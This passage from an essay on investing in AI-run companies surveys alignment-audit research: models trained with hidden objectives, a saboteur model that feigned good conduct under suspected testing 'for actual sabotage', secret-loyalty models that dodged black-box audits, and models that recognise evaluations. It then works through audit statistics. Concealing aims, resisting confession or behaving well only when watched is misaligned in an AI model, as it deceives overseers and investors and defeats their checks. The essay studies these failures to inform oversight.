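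Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many decisions the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI gets only information that distinguishes 1% of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. A company could similarly limit the share of spending that is based only on what the AI reports. This would reduce the damage from a hidden aim but wouldn't reveal whether there is one.

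### Audits that search for a planted aim

Outside records can show what an AI did with money but not why. An alignment audit tries to find out why. Researchers test these audits by training a model to have a hidden aim and checking whether auditors who haven't been told the aim can find it.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to keep quiet about it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated identified the objective. That is encouraging, but it was only four attempts on one model.

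Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Single agents tended to fixate on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, tools that read the model's internal activity led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water. Such tools and a search of the training data were crucial to finding the objective.

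AuditBench is broader, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With its best tool, the rate rose to 58%. That tool had another model write many opening passages, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

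Success rates varied widely with how the models had been trained. The investigator succeeded about 51% of the time, across all tools, with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. With models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing, it succeeded 22% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a model with a naturally acquired aim would resemble.

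These rates also depend on lenient scoring. The investigator could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. An investor who received ten theories about an AI manager, nine of them wrong, would not know what to do. Because every model in the benchmark had something to hide, the success rates also don't measure how often an audit would accuse an innocent model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly. The automated report alone caught only one saboteur, because its averages hid clear evidence against the other two.

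The saboteurs had no training in hiding from auditors, so this was an easy case. Still, one of them reasoned a little like the patient AI in the argument. When it received an improper request that it thought might be a test, it considered that refusing could build trust and give it more autonomy later "for actual sabotage". It refused, and because its conduct was perfect, the auditors could see the problem only in the reasoning it had written down.

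*How to train your model organism* (2026) covers 163 models with planted medical biases about race, gender or age. Audits found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When auditors could only talk to the models, they succeeded much more often with models that tended to put the bias into words (a correlation of 0.79), so an AI that never mentions its aim would be much harder to expose through conversation alone.

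The experiment closest to a hidden aim had the worst detection results. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to secretly serve one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them about 70% of the time. In other situations, the models behaved normally. Auditors used five techniques, ranging from direct questions to making the model write both sides of a conversation. They never detected the loyalty, even when they knew which situations triggered it. Once they knew whom the model served, direct questions exposed the loyalty in up to 17% of attempts.

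An investor usually won't know whom or what an AI serves, so zero is the more relevant figure. However, the auditors could not look inside the models or at their training data. When Lamerton and Roger had another AI read samples of the training data, it picked out the planted examples, though less reliably as those examples became rarer.

Better tools may help expose a hidden aim. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that makes a model report what it has learned, and this method beat every other on AuditBench. It requires the ability to modify the model, so most investors can't use it unless the developer does the work.

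### AIs that recognise a test

An audit can fail even with good tools if the AI knows it is being audited. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily have bad intentions, since an honest model could notice the same clues. But in Anthropic's 2025 simulations, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. An AI that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would have shown how it normally behaves in only about 4% of the institute's cases.

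More realistic tests would help only partly. An impatient AI might misbehave as soon as it believed a situation was real, but a patient one would still wait for higher stakes. To expose a patient AI, a test would have to imitate a situation in which the AI could take everything and keep it. That would be hard to fake, since the AI would presumably check whether the situation was real.

An AI that no test would catch can still be restrained by uncertainty about when it is being tested. Fudenberg and Liang mention a 2024 paper by Chen and co-authors, who proposed not telling an AI which of its tasks are tests. In that model, misaligned AIs with imperfect memories either slip eventually or behave well to avoid detection. As in the earlier calculation about betrayal, a big enough chance of failure makes honesty the better choice. But if honest service is worth 100 to the AI and seizing the company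 is worth 1,000, the AI will stay honest only if it thinks the chance of a test is above 90%.

Auditors can also read the text in which a model reasons before it acts, as they did with the saboteur, but this method may not keep working. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

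Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. But it acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. A patient AI's hidden aim would be this kind of misalignment.

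METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

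The limited abilities of current models offer little reassurance to an investor in an AI-run company. The argument about investors concerns an AI that can plan for years and manage a complicated business better than its human rivals. As models approach that level, their limits become a weaker reason to trust them.

### What an ordinary investor could examine

Most companies rent their AI from a developer over the internet. They can typically send the model instructions and read its answers, but can't inspect its internal activity or training data. An investor normally gets no more access than the company has. AuditBench's most effective tools require control over the raw text that the model continues, which a developer may not offer. Without those tools, the investor can expect something like the 35.5% success rate of ordinary chat, or the 0% of Lamerton and Roger's auditors.

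Professional evaluators get more access, though how much varies a great deal. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic began that month to give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. They received company computers and desks, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

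Even when an evaluator has good access, outsiders may not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help its competitors. An investor who relies on a published assessment may therefore have to trust the evaluator's judgement, much as Madoff's clients trusted the SEC's. Unlike the SEC, METR disclosed what kind of evidence was missing.

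A developer's audit also leaves out the instructions and memories that the company's copy of the model works with. Anthropic's risk report treats customers' use as less likely to cause a catastrophe than use inside Anthropic. That may be right, but an investor could lose everything in an event too small to count as a catastrophe.

The investor's one advantage over the developer is access to the company. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models misbehaved mostly on work like Anthropic's own, and would have been hard to tell from harmless models without realistic examples of that work. A retailer's realistic examples are its orders, supplier emails and past decisions. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a study from March 2026 on giving auditors real deployment resources so that the model being tested can't easily tell a test from normal use. An investor could ask the retailer for a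 copy of its AI, with its instructions and memories, and run it on real records altered to include, for instance, an unguarded account holding more money than the company is worth.

Somebody other than the AI would have to make that copy, because the AI could leave out a revealing memory. If the retailer uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the investor's experts could also examine its internal activity. They would need to confirm that the retailer runs the same version and hasn't trained it further.

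### The audit step in numbers

In the earlier example, 275 ventures passed the investor's ordinary checks, and 6 of them had a hidden aim. Suppose all 275 now undergo an alignment audit that flags 75% of those with a hidden aim and 10% of the rest.

| Kind of venture | Passed ordinary checks | Flagged by the audit | Left if investors reject all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, hidden aim | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
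| Fraud | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Sound, honest | 264 | 26.4 | 237.6 |
| All | 275 | 31.4 | 243.6 |

The audit raises about 31 flags, of which about 14% are correct. Its likelihood ratio is 75 ÷ 10 = 7.5, far better than anything in ordinary due diligence. Rejecting every flagged venture cuts the share with a hidden aim from 2.2% to about 0.6%. But it also means turning away around 26 honest companies to keep out four or five dangerous ones, which many investors would resist even if somebody else paid for the audits.

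These rates are illustrative. The 75% happens to equal the share of teams that won Anthropic's 2025 game, but those teams were looking for one planted objective. The 10% false-alarm rate is a guess, and the real rate could be much higher. When Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor knew exactly what to look for, their smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits when it had not been trained to be loyal, compared with 40% when it had.

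Investors could audit flagged ventures a second time. If a second audit of the 31 flagged ventures had the same rates and its mistakes were independent of the first audit's, it would flag about 6 of them, and more than half of those would have a hidden aim. If investors rejected only the ventures that both audits flagged, they would turn away fewer than three honest companies, and about 1% of the remaining ventures would have a hidden aim. But two audits that both relied on chatting with the AI would probably make many of the same mistakes.

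AIs that recognise audits would worsen these figures more. Suppose most of the misaligned AIs behave well during the audit, so that it catches 15% of them instead of 75%, while still wrongly flagging 10% of the other AIs. The audit then flags about 28 companies, roughly one of them correctly. If investors reject all 28, the share of companies with hidden aims falls only from 2.2% to 2.1%, and each remaining company can truthfully advertise that it has passed an alignment audit.
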